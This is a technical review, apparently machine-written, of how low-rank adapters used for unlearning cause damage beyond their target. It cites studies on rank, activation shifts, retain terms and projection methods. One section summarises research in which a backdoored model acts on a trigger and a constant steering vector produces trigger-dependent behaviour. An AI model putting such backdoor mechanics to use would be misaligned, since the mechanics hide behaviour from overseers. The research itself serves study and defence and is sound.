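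Schulman later showed (2025) that adapters can learn as much as full fine-tuning when the data fit their capacity. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) predict how strong an update must be before intruders appear in a given layer. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two for 82 per cent of layers. When the updates were kept equal in overall size, the forgetting came from layers that had crossed the threshold. Full fine-tuning stays well below the threshold because it spreads the update over many directions.

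Spreading an update of fixed size over more directions can make it much weaker in each one. If two updates to a 4096 by 4096 matrix have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), but one is spread evenly over 8 directions and the other over all 4096, the first is √512, or about 23, times as strong in each of its directions. The actual difference is usually smaller, because real updates are less even and full fine-tuning on a single token is itself a rank-one change.

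Neither study of intruder dimensions tests unlearning, but their results suggest that a low rank could be harmful only if the update is strong. Gradient ascent seems likely to produce strong updates because its loss has no lower limit, so it would be worth checking unlearning adapters for intruder dimensions.

### Layers and training length

The choice of layers to adapt can matter more than the number of trained parameters. In Schulman's experiments on learning, rank-256 adapters on the attention layers did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers, although both had about the same number of parameters.

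*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* provides a test on unlearning, using UUE to remove 1 per cent of the TOFU authors from Phi-1.5B.

| Layers changed | Overlap on the target (%) | Overlap on retained authors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 39.2 | 67.2 |
| 10–15 | 31.8 | 92.3 |
| 18–23 | 65.5 | 92.0 |

Changing the early layers lowered scores on the retained authors by about 25 points more than changing the middle layers did. The largest difference between UUE and UUE-L on any retained score was 1.1 points. Comparing a rank-4 adapter on early layers with a rank-32 adapter on middle layers would therefore be a poor test of the effect of rank.

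Training length has a similar effect. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that, over five passes of unlearning on Qwen3.5-27B, forgetting improved mainly during the first two or three. With gradient ascent, a local utility score fell from about 0.92 to 0.74 over the five passes. It is unclear whether these runs used adapters, but if one rank is trained for two passes and another for five, a decline like this could be mistaken for an effect of rank. Training each rank for the same number of steps doesn't solve the problem, because this can suppress the target by different amounts at different ranks.

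### Comparing ranks at equal suppression

None of these comparisons matches the level of suppression across ranks and then measures the damage at many distances from the target. UNLINK-VL comes closest, because it tests neighbours separately, but it uses only one adapter rank and one group of neighbours.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would train adapters of ranks 1, 8, 64 and 512, and fully fine-tune a separate copy of the model, on the same forget set with the same objective. All the adapters would cover the same layers, and the researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each rank and use several random seeds. They would save checkpoints often and choose the one at which each run had lowered the log-odds of the target answers by a fixed amount. They would also need to match runs on reworded questions, since two models can agree on the original wording and differ on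 paraphrases. They could then use RippleBench to plot a ripple curve for each run, measuring log-odds as well as accuracy so that small losses remain visible.

If low rank limits spillover, the low-rank adapters should show smaller losses across the curve. If it causes spillover because the adapter cannot separate the target from its neighbours, they should show larger losses near the target. Theory also predicts random cross-talk that shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. This should appear as differences between seeds on distant topics, even if the average curves coincide. If all the curves coincide and results vary equally between seeds at every rank, rank has little effect on spillover.

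Ideally, the experiment would include runs both with and without neighbours in the retain set. Without them, the loss doesn't reward a high-rank adapter for using its extra directions to avoid damaging those neighbours, so its curve might match the low-rank one even if the adapter could make a more selective update.

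## Evidence from inside the model: what the adapter adds to the activations

Accuracy and refusal rates register damage only once an answer has changed. To see smaller effects, researchers can run a prompt with the adapter on and off and subtract the activations:

$$\Delta_\ell(x) = h_\ell^{\text{with}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{without}}(x)$$

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ for one token. If the adapter changes a single matrix and the activation is measured at that matrix's output, the difference is exactly the correction (α/r)BAx. With adapters in many layers, the difference also includes the changes from earlier adapters and the resulting changes in the frozen layers' outputs.

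Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, measured these differences for adapters of ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 42 layers. The adapters were trained to follow general instructions, not to suppress anything. The average length of the differences grew from about 20 at layer 5 to between 321 and 345 at layer 38. Part of that growth occurs because the differences accumulate across layers. Ordinary activations usually get longer with depth too, so the adapter's relative influence may have grown much less. Rank had little effect, since the longest average at layer 38 exceeded the shortest by under 8 per cent.

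### Conditional changes and constant shifts

A conditional change appears only when the prompt contains the target or something similar. A constant shift adds the same vector on every prompt, and it comes from the large component that all activations share, as explained in the theory section. The two should produce different spillover.

| Prompt | Conditional change | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|
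| Target | full correction | the shared vector |
| Neighbour | part of the correction, depending on overlap | the shared vector |
| Unrelated prompt | almost nothing | the shared vector |

A constant shift would account for the damage to the oboe and the bell cote, which occurred whatever concept Bui and colleagues erased.

A real adapter can do both. A simple way to express the mixture is

$$C = \frac{\big\|\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x)]\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\Delta(x)\|^2\big]}$$

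where the averages run over many prompts. C is 1 if every prompt gets the same vector and close to 0 if the vectors point in unrelated directions. Suppose that all the vectors point the same way, but half have length 1 and half have length 3. C is then 4/5, so a fairly high value still leaves room for a threefold difference in strength between prompts.

### Adapters that act like one steering vector

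The best-known evidence for a constant shift comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They used four tasks from earlier research to study why a model trained on narrow examples can answer questions that the examples never covered.

| Task | Training examples | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | always choosing the risky option, or always the safe one, without labels | describing its own attitude to risk |
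| Risk backdoor | choosing the risky option only when a trigger appears | reporting that it has a backdoor |
| Locations | distances and directions from a city with a code name | naming the city and answering questions about it |
| Functions | outputs of a numerical function with a code name | describing the function |

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 3 12B, either in all layers or on one matrix in a single layer. Except on the backdoor task, the best single-layer adapter did at least as well as the all-layer adapter. On Locations and Functions, the all-layer adapters almost completely failed the later test, probably because they overfitted the training examples. The analysis of what the adapter adds therefore concerns single-layer adapters, while most unlearning adapters cover many layers.

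For three of the tasks, the comparison used the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar, which gave 40 difference vectors per adapter. The cosine between two of these vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1, even when one came from the training example and the other from the Nelson passage. Low rank alone would not explain this, because two random mixtures of 64 equally strong, perpendicular directions have a typical cosine of about 0.1. The adapters were therefore using far fewer directions than their rank allowed.

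Absolute cosine similarity, however, does not depend on the vectors' length or sign. An adapter would pass this test perfectly even if it added a long vector on training examples and a short one on naval history, or added opposite vectors on the two. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe the adapter as "(conditionally)" adding a vector along a single direction.

They then tried to replace the adapter with a fixed vector, applied at the same strength for every prompt. One version was the main direction among the adapter's difference vectors, and another was the average of those vectors after rescaling each to length one. On the Functions task, these vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. A constant vector thus reproduces part of what the adapter does, and the rest could include varying the strength in useful ways.

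Vectors trained from scratch, without an adapter, did better, matching or beating the adapters on all three tasks other than the backdoor. For the risk tasks, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the last token before the answer. For Locations and Functions, they added it only at the tokens of the code name, so by design it affects only prompts that contain the name. The Locations and Functions results therefore show that a single direction is enough, but not that it could be added on every prompt.

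Some of the vectors were also interpretable. Wang and colleagues converted the vector from a model trained on safe choices directly into the tokens it made most likely. The top ten included "lowering", "cautious" and words for reduction in several languages. They suggest that the base model already has a representation of caution, which other parts of the network use, and that training simply finds it. If suppression worked similarly, training an adapter might find a general tendency to refuse or claim ignorance, which would affect far more than the target.

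The vectors for the other tasks were not readable in this way, and many different vectors seem to have the same effect. Training on the same function with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. Two suppressing adapters could therefore remove the same target but shift unrelated prompts in different directions. This is another reason to test several seeds, besides the random cross-talk that low rank causes.

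### How a constant vector can have a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues trained a constant vector that made the model behave differently depending on whether the backdoor trigger was present. It worked almost perfectly on new examples of the trained choice, even though they added it at the last token with or without the trigger. This is surprising because a constant vector would seem unable to make the model's behaviour depend on the trigger.

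Attention can explain how. When a model processes the last token, it decides how much to use each earlier token j by comparing a query, W_Q h, with a key, W_K h_j. Leaving aside scaling and normalisation, adding a vector v to the last token's activation h changes the score by

$$(W_Qv)\cdot(W_Kh_j)$$

The vector v is the same on every prompt, but the change depends on h_j. It can be large when token j is the trigger and close to zero otherwise. The last token then draws information from the trigger only when the prompt contains one.

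To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the base model. The trigger stopped working when they did this in every layer, which suggests that the vector acts through attention, though they call this evidence preliminary. The model also failed the intended test of reporting the backdoor, with either the vector or the adapter, so the experiment shows learned conditional behaviour but no wider generalisation.

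A large constant shift therefore does not prove large spillover. The shift could suppress output about a pathogen only when the prompt names it, and have little effect on a recipe for soup. Measuring damage requires examining the model's outputs or predictions as well as its activations.

### The replication on behavioural self-awareness

In November 2025, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues extended the result to other models and behaviours in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to make risky choices, one to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word. They then asked each model about its behaviour, for example whether it writes secure or insecure code. The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

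| Setting | Larger adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Vector extracted from adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 82 | 85 | 76 | 87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 72 | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 68 | 56 | 53 | 61 |

A rank-one adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so replacing it with a fixed vector tests whether the strength has to vary with the prompt. Fixing the strength lowered performance by at most 9 points, and the directly trained vectors did no worse than the rank-one adapters. The larger adapters did better in the word game, which may need more than one direction.

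Each vector was specific to its behaviour. In a further experiment on one model, the cosines between vectors for risky choices and vectors for insecure code ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied a vector from one behaviour to the other, the model described the second behaviour in only 10 to 22 per cent of answers. Removing the part of each vector that overlapped with the other behaviour's vector made little difference. So a constant shift of this kind depends on the training data. Refusals may be an exception, given the earlier evidence that one direction can control them across many kinds of request.

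The replication supports the idea that an adapter can act like a fixed vector, but all the test questions were about the trained behaviour, so it doesn't measure how that vector affects answers about anything else.

### Traces of the training subject in unrelated text

The evidence more relevant to spillover comes from text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 narrowly trained models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they started from. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences.

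Minder and colleagues ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary texts and, for the first five tokens, subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's. They averaged these differences across texts at each position. Changes from training that depended on the particular text would mostly cancel out, leaving those that were the same across texts.

The researchers read the averages with a program that inserts a vector into a model and lists the tokens that the vector makes most likely. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model. For the model trained on number sequences, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the averaged difference to a model's activations while it answered ordinary requests also made it produce text that resembled the training data.

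Minder and colleagues then gave these results to GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the 33 models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. It was less successful at identifying details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30 per cent of the models with the activation results and 1 per cent without them. Another language model graded the answers, though changing the grader had little effect.

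A readable trace could still be harmless, so they also tested what the shift does. Let Δ̄ be the averaged difference. At each token, they removed the part of the actual difference that lay along it:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{with}} - \frac{\bar\Delta\cdot(h^{\text{with}}-h^{\text{without}})}{\|\bar\Delta\|^2}\,\bar\Delta$$

In three small models with false facts, removing the constant part of the change made predictions on the training documents worse, so that part had been useful there. In two of the three, removing it improved predictions on ordinary text, so it had been causing some of the spillover. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions on ordinary text became slightly worse, but removing comparison directions did about as much harm, so it is unclear whether the constant part affected spillover in that model.

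Minder and colleagues explain the shift as overfitting. If every training document concerns cake baking, the model can reduce its loss by favouring cake baking in every context, since nothing in the data penalises that. They tested this by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000, GPT-5 no longer earned an average grade above 2 for any of the models. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web texts reduced the traces to the level of the base model, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

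Broad training left much weaker traces. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or none, and training on a moderately broad field left partial ones. This fits the results from Prasanth K, whose adapters were trained on 10,000 varied instructions. A program trained to reconstruct those adapters' activation differences from a dictionary of 16,384 directions still had an error of 34 to 65 per cent of the differences' length on new text. If the adapter had added one constant vector, the program could have reproduced it almost exactly with its constant term.

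The choice of tokens matters too. The first five tokens of a text reveal little about its subject, so an adapter could react to them because the text might still turn out to be about cakes. Traces generally carried less information at later positions, so some of what looks constant at the beginning of a text may be a conditional change that fades as the subject becomes clear. Wang and colleagues avoided early tokens because the difference vectors sometimes spiked there, but still found nearly parallel vectors at the end of an unrelated passage.

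### From added traits to suppression

Training gave all these models a new fact, habit or skill. Applying the results to adapters that suppress something is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured C directly for such an adapter. Some of the 33 models in the study of traces may also have been trained without low-rank adapters.

Some unlearning runs probably produce a similar shift, because the algebra behind it does not depend on the loss and forget sets are often as uniform as the cake documents. A constant push towards "I don't know" lowers the loss on every refusal example, just as a constant push towards baking lowered it on the cake documents.

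Other runs seem less likely to produce a large constant shift. A retain set serves the same purpose as the mixed-in web text. Methods that lower the probability of many different answers have no single replacement concept to push towards. The facts in a forget set about unrelated people have less in common than 40,000 documents about one invented fact. A large constant shift is therefore most likely in adapters that learn one fixed refusal from a narrow forget set without retain data.

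The closest test on suppression is *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025). Sondej and Yang identify the directions that activations and gradients commonly share, and remove them before calculating each unlearning update. Because each token's update follows its activation, the remaining update responds mainly to what distinguishes the facts to be forgotten. They report that this method unlearns hazardous facts without disrupting general performance, as one would expect if shared directions accounted for much of the damage. This evidence is indirect because it does not separate a constant shift from several other kinds of overlap, and the method isn't specific to low-rank adapters.

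### Where unlearning adapters change the model most

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, looked inside models with adapters trained to suppress harmful answers. They trained rank-32 adapters on three models that process text and images: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. The loss combined gradient ascent on harmful answers, training towards a fixed refusal, and a penalty for departing from the original model on harmless prompts. They trained some adapters on harmful text and others on harmful images.

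For each layer, they added up the overall size of the weight change in all the adapted matrices:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\|B_\ell A_\ell\|_F$$

Layers 24 to 31, near the output, received disproportionately large updates in all three models. Text and image training distributed their updates similarly across layers, with correlations from 0.55 in LLaVA to 0.71 in IDEFICS.

Balaji and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning changes the decision about what to answer more than the model's early processing of the prompt. But a large weight change can have a small effect, because the effect also depends on the activations that the matrix receives. The most heavily changed layers are also not necessarily the best ones to train. ELM worked best with adapters on layers 4 to 7, and middle layers worked better than late ones in the previous section's tests on invented authors.

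They then compared activations before and after unlearning, using 100 prompts each of harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among the prompts between the two models. A value of 1 means the pattern is unchanged. CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and then fell sharply, most of all for harmful prompts of the kind used in training. The drop began earliest in InstructBLIP, at around layer 20.

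CKA cannot detect a constant shift, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears for a conditional change confined to late layers. CKA subtracts each model's average activation before comparing the two models, so adding the same vector to the activations for all 100 prompts in a group leaves it at exactly 1. It would therefore miss a large constant shift in the early layers, or a vector that the adapter added for every harmful prompt and for no safe ones.

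CKA can stay high even when behaviour changes sharply. In one of Balaji and colleagues' tests, LLaVA complied with 86 per cent of harmful requests in images before unlearning from text and 1 per cent afterwards, yet CKA for those images only fell to 0.95. They attribute this to a decision boundary near the output that text and images share. A nearly constant shift in the activations could also explain it. Averaging the difference in raw activations over safe prompts, as Minder and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

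### Two forms of suppression in 23 unlearned models

In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship programme published a study of 23 publicly available language models that had undergone unlearning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they used 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help in a cyberattack. In the standard test, accuracy fell towards chance, while general performance held up.

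Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Some right answers may rank first only because they sound more plausible than the alternatives, so a model that had never learned the material would be a useful comparison. Still, suppressed knowledge often remains in a model after unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some tests give the model substantial new information, which can make unlearning look shallower than it is. That objection applies less to a comparison of probabilities, which requires no further training.

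The study found two forms of suppression. In the first, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, but still respond weakly to other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts how the model calculates its answer. Because this change is conditional, a model can fail questions about cyberattacks while keeping its general performance. The methods with the best scores in the standard test worked this way.

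Such a change could still damage the model's answers to harmless questions on related topics. The neurons respond to cybersecurity text, which includes questions about choosing a safe password or repairing a vulnerable server. If the neurons respond to those questions as strongly as to harmful ones, the noise should disrupt the answers to both. A general benchmark would hardly show this damage, for the same reason that MMLU did not reveal damage to facts near the target.

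In the second form, the model seems to work out the right answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. Infobae lists gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR as methods that work this way. The damage extends beyond cybersecurity to other text. This is consistent with RippleBench, where TAR caused heavy losses at every distance, and with the wide damage from gradient ascent on Wikipedia passages. The late suppression also resembles the large late-layer updates that Balaji and colleagues found, since their loss included gradient ascent.

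These findings are only loosely tied to low-rank adapters. They cover only the systems and methods that Shone and Dunlap tested, as Inc. Russia notes, and neither news report states how many of the 23 models used adapters. Suppression in the late layers that also affects other text could come from a constant shift, a conditional change that responds to too many prompts, or general damage to the last layers. A constant shift would produce a high C on unrelated text, while a conditional change would produce a difference that varies with the prompt.

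## Attempts to confine the effect, and what they show about its cause

If removing a suspected cause of spillover reduces the spillover while the target stays equally suppressed, that supports the explanation. Four recent remedies allow this kind of test. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues change how training balances forgetting against retention. Ju and colleagues stop the adapter from responding to the directions that retained text uses, and Ronchetti does the same with harmless text from the target's field. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weakens the adapter on prompts that look unlike the target.

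| Study | What the remedy removes | Test closest to the target | Comparison without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | poor balance in training | knowledge from the retain documents | yes |
| Ju and colleagues | overlap with retained text | exam subjects next to the hazardous field | yes, but only on invented authors |
| Ronchetti | overlap with harmless text in the same field | willingness to answer harmless questions in that field | yes, on one model |
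| Gong and colleagues | most of the effect on prompts far from the target | celebrities and artistic styles to keep | no |

Only Ju and colleagues check whether answers in a neighbouring field are still correct, and they didn't run that check with the projection switched off. In all four studies, the researchers test their own methods, which they had an incentive to tune more carefully than the competing ones. Comparing a method with and without one component is therefore more informative than comparing it with competing methods.

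### Repairing retained behaviour before each forgetting step

BLADE, the method by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, alternates between two kinds of training step. It first takes three fast steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage. It then takes one slower step that lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{forget}+\lambda(\mathcal{L}_{retain}-\varepsilon)+\frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,\mathcal{L}_{retain}-\varepsilon)^2$$

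where ε is the highest acceptable retain loss. The weight λ rises when the retain loss exceeds ε. When the loss is below ε, λ falls again, but only a tenth as fast for a gap of the same size. A violation therefore leaves retention with a higher weight for a long time.

The forgetting loss increases the model's uncertainty about each token of the forget text until the uncertainty, measured by entropy, reaches 70 per cent of the maximum, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 70 per cent is as uncertain as an even choice among about 1,400 of them.

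The most useful results come from Llama-2-7B on a benchmark whose forget set is the text of the Harry Potter books. Each row below changes one part of BLADE.

| Version | Score on target knowledge (%) | Score on retained knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.0 | 65.8 |
| No repair steps | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Forgetting loss without the early stop | 16.1 | 60.4 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of adapters | 0.2 | 30.6 |
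| No retain term in the forgetting step | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Gradient ascent as the forgetting loss | 0.6 | 6.0 |

A model retrained without the books scored 30.3 on target knowledge and 68.7 on retained knowledge, so most versions suppressed the target more than necessary.

The method's distinctive repair steps made little difference. Removing them lowered retained knowledge by 2.7 points but also suppressed the target slightly more, and each result comes from a single run. Removing the retain term from the forgetting step did far more damage, even though the repair steps apparently stayed in place. Retained knowledge seems to need protection during the forgetting step itself, because repairs between steps did not make up for the missing retain term.

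Toufikuzzaman and colleagues take the same result as evidence that the changing weight λ is essential. But they set both λ and ρ to zero, which removes the retain term altogether. To test whether λ has to change, they would need a run with λ fixed at a reasonable value.

The last row supports the view that the training objective causes much of the damage. With gradient ascent, the model lost nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep, despite the low rank, the repair steps and the adaptive retain term.

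Toufikuzzaman and colleagues read the row for full fine-tuning as evidence that a low rank limits spillover, but the result could come from oversized training steps. Full fine-tuning also suppressed the target much more strongly than the adapters did. The design of the comparison suggests that full fine-tuning used the learning rates chosen for adapters, which by Schulman's ratio would be about ten times too high for full fine-tuning.

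These scores measure retained knowledge only on the benchmark's retain data, where Dolgova and Stich's theorem predicts the best protection, so they don't measure spillover onto concepts outside the retain set.

BLADE gave a weak result on a second benchmark, where the forget and retain sets are hard to separate. Both sets consist of BBC news articles, and their vocabularies have a cosine similarity of 0.957, compared with 0.391 for the Harry Potter benchmark. After BLADE, the model still scored 54.5 on target knowledge, compared with 32.4 for a retrained model. Its retained score was 49.0, compared with 55.2. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that overlap between the sets explains this, which would make sense because a retain term that protects shared directions also protects the target. But the benchmarks differ in other ways too. For example, the news benchmark has 889 forget documents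 and the Harry Potter benchmark has four.

### Blocking the directions that retained text uses

A retain term penalises damage after the adapter has started to cause it. Null-space projection prevents some of that damage by construction. Ju and colleagues use the update

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAP$$

where P removes the retain set's main directions from the activation before A reads it. To find those directions, they run the original model on the retain set and record one activation per example at each adapted matrix. They keep enough directions to cover 90 per cent of the squared length captured by the 128 strongest, and fix P before training begins.

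Suppose that activations have two coordinates and the retain set uses only the first, so the projection P sets the first coordinate to zero. The target activation and the row of the trained rank-one adapter are both (0.6, 0.8). Without the projection, the target gets a correction of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. With the projection, the target's activation becomes (0, 0.8) and the correction falls to 0.64, so training has to make the adapter 1/0.64 times as strong to suppress the target fully. The table compares the two adapters at equal suppression.

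| Input | Activation | Ordinary adapter | Projected adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour in the retain set | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Neighbour missing from the retain set | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The projection leaves the first neighbour unchanged while still changing the target. In effect, it produces the selective row from the theory section without relying on the loss. But the second neighbour now gets a larger correction than the target. Projection can therefore move spillover from concepts the retain set covers to ones it doesn't.

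Now add the second neighbour to the retain set. The retained directions fill the whole plane, P becomes zero, and

$$BAPx=0$$

for every input x, including the target. Training cannot get round this, because the gradients for A and B also depend on Px and are zero too. In a real layer, some of the target's activation will usually lie outside the retained directions. If that part has only 5 per cent of the activation's length, however, the adapter's row must be 20 times as long to produce the full correction, and any unprotected input in the same direction gets the amplified effect.

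The projection also does not fully protect the retain set. If 10 per cent of an activation's squared length lies outside the blocked directions, the part outside is still 32 per cent as long as the whole activation. Ju and colleagues also estimate the directions from a single token in each example, but the adapter acts on every token.

The parts of the method were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by unlearning 5 per cent of the TOFU authors. The training loss has three terms: one trains the model to refuse politely, one uses gradient ascent to make the original answer less likely, and one aims to preserve what the model should retain.

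| Version | Original answers still extractable (%) | Overlap with reference answers on retained authors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| Full method | 0.0 | 96.3 |
| No projection | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| No retain term | 0.0 | 29.7 |
| No push against the original answer | 83.0 | 98.0 |

The projection recovered 6.1 of the 7.8 points that an ordinary adapter lost. This is fairly direct evidence that overlap with retained activations causes some of the damage, since the projection removes that overlap and leaves the objective unchanged. The adapters with and without the projection also appear to suppress the target equally, although a score of zero can hide differences in strength.

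The retain term mattered about ten times as much. Without it, the score for retained authors fell to 29.7 even with the projection P in place, which suggests that overlap with the blocked directions was not the only cause of the damage. Gradient ascent can keep enlarging the adapter, so even the small part of each retained activation that gets through P can eventually do serious harm. When Ju and colleagues removed the gradient ascent term, the damage to retained authors disappeared, but most of the original answers could still be extracted.

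Rank also had little influence with the projection in place. The score on retained authors stayed nearly flat from rank 8 to rank 128.

To test the effect on neighbouring knowledge, Ju and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology or cybersecurity, then measured its accuracy on harmless MMLU subjects close to each field, such as genetics for biology.

| Field | Model | Hazardous questions (%) | All of MMLU (%) | Neighbouring subjects (%) |
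|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | original | 63.6 | 57.7 | 64.9 |
| Biology | unlearned | 27.3 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| Cybersecurity | original | 44.7 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| Cybersecurity | unlearned | 27.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |

Scores on neighbouring subjects fell by 1.0 point for biology and 3.0 for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity result fits the usual pattern of more damage near the target than on average, but the biology result does not. These are whole school and university subjects, so a loss confined to the few topics closest to the target would barely change the scores. Suppression was fairly robust to rewording. Accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed below 30 per cent when Ju and colleagues translated them or put them inside prompts designed to get round safeguards.

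The comparison with rival methods is much less convincing. In Ju and colleagues' tests, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU score to 23.0 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Dang and colleagues used a similar method on the same model and achieved similar suppression with a far smaller loss of accuracy. Even the ELM adapter, which has no projection, lost only 1.9 points on MMLU, compared with 1.2 for Ju and colleagues' method, which suppressed slightly more. Much of the large advantage that Ju and colleagues report therefore comes from how badly the rival methods performed in their tests.

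### Harmless text from the target's own field

Ronchetti tries to solve the problem in the example above, where the retain set lacks a neighbour of the target. If P is computed from general web text, it protects the directions used for trivia and everyday language. But the model may answer questions about repairing a vulnerable server using other directions, close to those for attacking one. Ronchetti therefore computes P from harmless questions that each have a hazardous counterpart, so that it protects the directions next to the target.

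Harmless text that is closer to the target protects neighbours better, but it also protects more of the target. At the extreme, forgetting becomes impossible, as in the second case in the example.

Ronchetti counts directions to check whether enough room remains. In the layers that the adapters change, 95 per cent of the squared length of harmless activations fits into 8 per cent of the available directions, leaving 92 per cent free. That estimate comes from 100 questions, while the projection used 2,076. In a related measurement elsewhere in the network, the protected share grew from 16 to 26.6 per cent as the number of questions rose from 100 to 500, so the actual share may be well above 8 per cent. The count also does not measure how much of the target's activation lies outside the protected directions. That amount was what mattered in the two-dimensional example, and if it is small, a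 large free space is no use.

Ronchetti trained rank-8 adapters on the last quarter of the layers in four small models, using a capped version of gradient ascent and no retain term. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share of hazardous requests that the model answered fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent, so the adapter mostly suppressed answers rather than removing knowledge. The projection probably did not cause the weak forgetting, since an ordinary adapter without it lowered accuracy only to 47.3 per cent.

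Ronchetti reports no loss on harmless questions from the target's field with the projected adapter. The same ordinary adapter, without the projection, showed no loss either, so this test can't show whether the projection prevents any. The test counts how often the model answers rather than refuses, without checking whether the answers are right. Nearly every version of every model answered nearly every time.

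Results on another model, Granite-4.2-3B, show how much such a test can miss.

| Squared length of harmless activations protected | Hazardous questions correct (%) | MMLU (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.4 | 52.4 | 99.6 |
| 90% | 28.5 | 32.4 | 99.8 |
| 95% | 28.1 | 32.3 | 99.8 |
| 99% | 33.3 | 43.3 | 99.6 |

At the 95 per cent setting, the model lost 20 points on MMLU but still agreed to answer almost every harmless request. Most MMLU subjects are far from the questions that define P, so this may be the missing-neighbour problem again, this time with general knowledge unprotected. Protecting 99 per cent halved both the MMLU loss and the forgetting. At both settings, MMLU fell by just under two points for every point of forgetting, so the stricter projection mostly weakened the whole adapter.

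One result might count as hidden spillover. When Ronchetti placed a harmless question and answer before a hazardous request, the model complied with none of the requests under the ordinary adapter and 15.8 per cent under the projected one. Ronchetti suggests that the ordinary adapter impairs the model's reading of the harmless example, so the example influences its response less. If so, the model should also answer harmless questions less well after such an example, which would be easy to test.

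Ronchetti's argument for using text from the same field remains reasonable. The best support comes from *What Should LLMs Forget*, where training more often on the nearest retain examples improved scores on neighbouring facts. A test of the argument for projection would build P once from general text and once from text in the target's field, train an adapter with each to the same level of suppression, and check whether each adapter answers harmless questions in that field correctly.

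### Gates

Retain training and projection both try to make a permanently active adapter harmless on other prompts. A gate makes it inactive instead. Gong and colleagues use the update

$$\Delta W(z)=g(z)\,B\,C(z)\,A$$

in an image generator, where z is a short summary of the prompt. The gate g(z) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the adapter. The core C(z) is a small matrix that mixes the r numbers from A differently for different prompts, so that one adapter can treat, say, a street fight and a battlefield differently.

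To build the gate, Gong and colleagues average the text encoder's vectors over the tokens of each target prompt and compress the result. They then describe the target prompts as a few overlapping clusters, three to five for each kind of unsafe content. Each cluster has a radius that covers a chosen share of its prompts. For a new prompt, let ratio R be its squared distance from a cluster's centre divided by the limit for that cluster, taking the smallest value over all clusters. Distances count for less in directions where the cluster is wide. The gate is

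$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-R)/0.2}}$$

It is 0.5 at the boundary, where R is 1, and changes quickly on either side. The values of R below are invented to show the consequences for the golf ball.

| Prompt | R | Gate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a golf ball" | 0.3 | 0.97 | suppressed |
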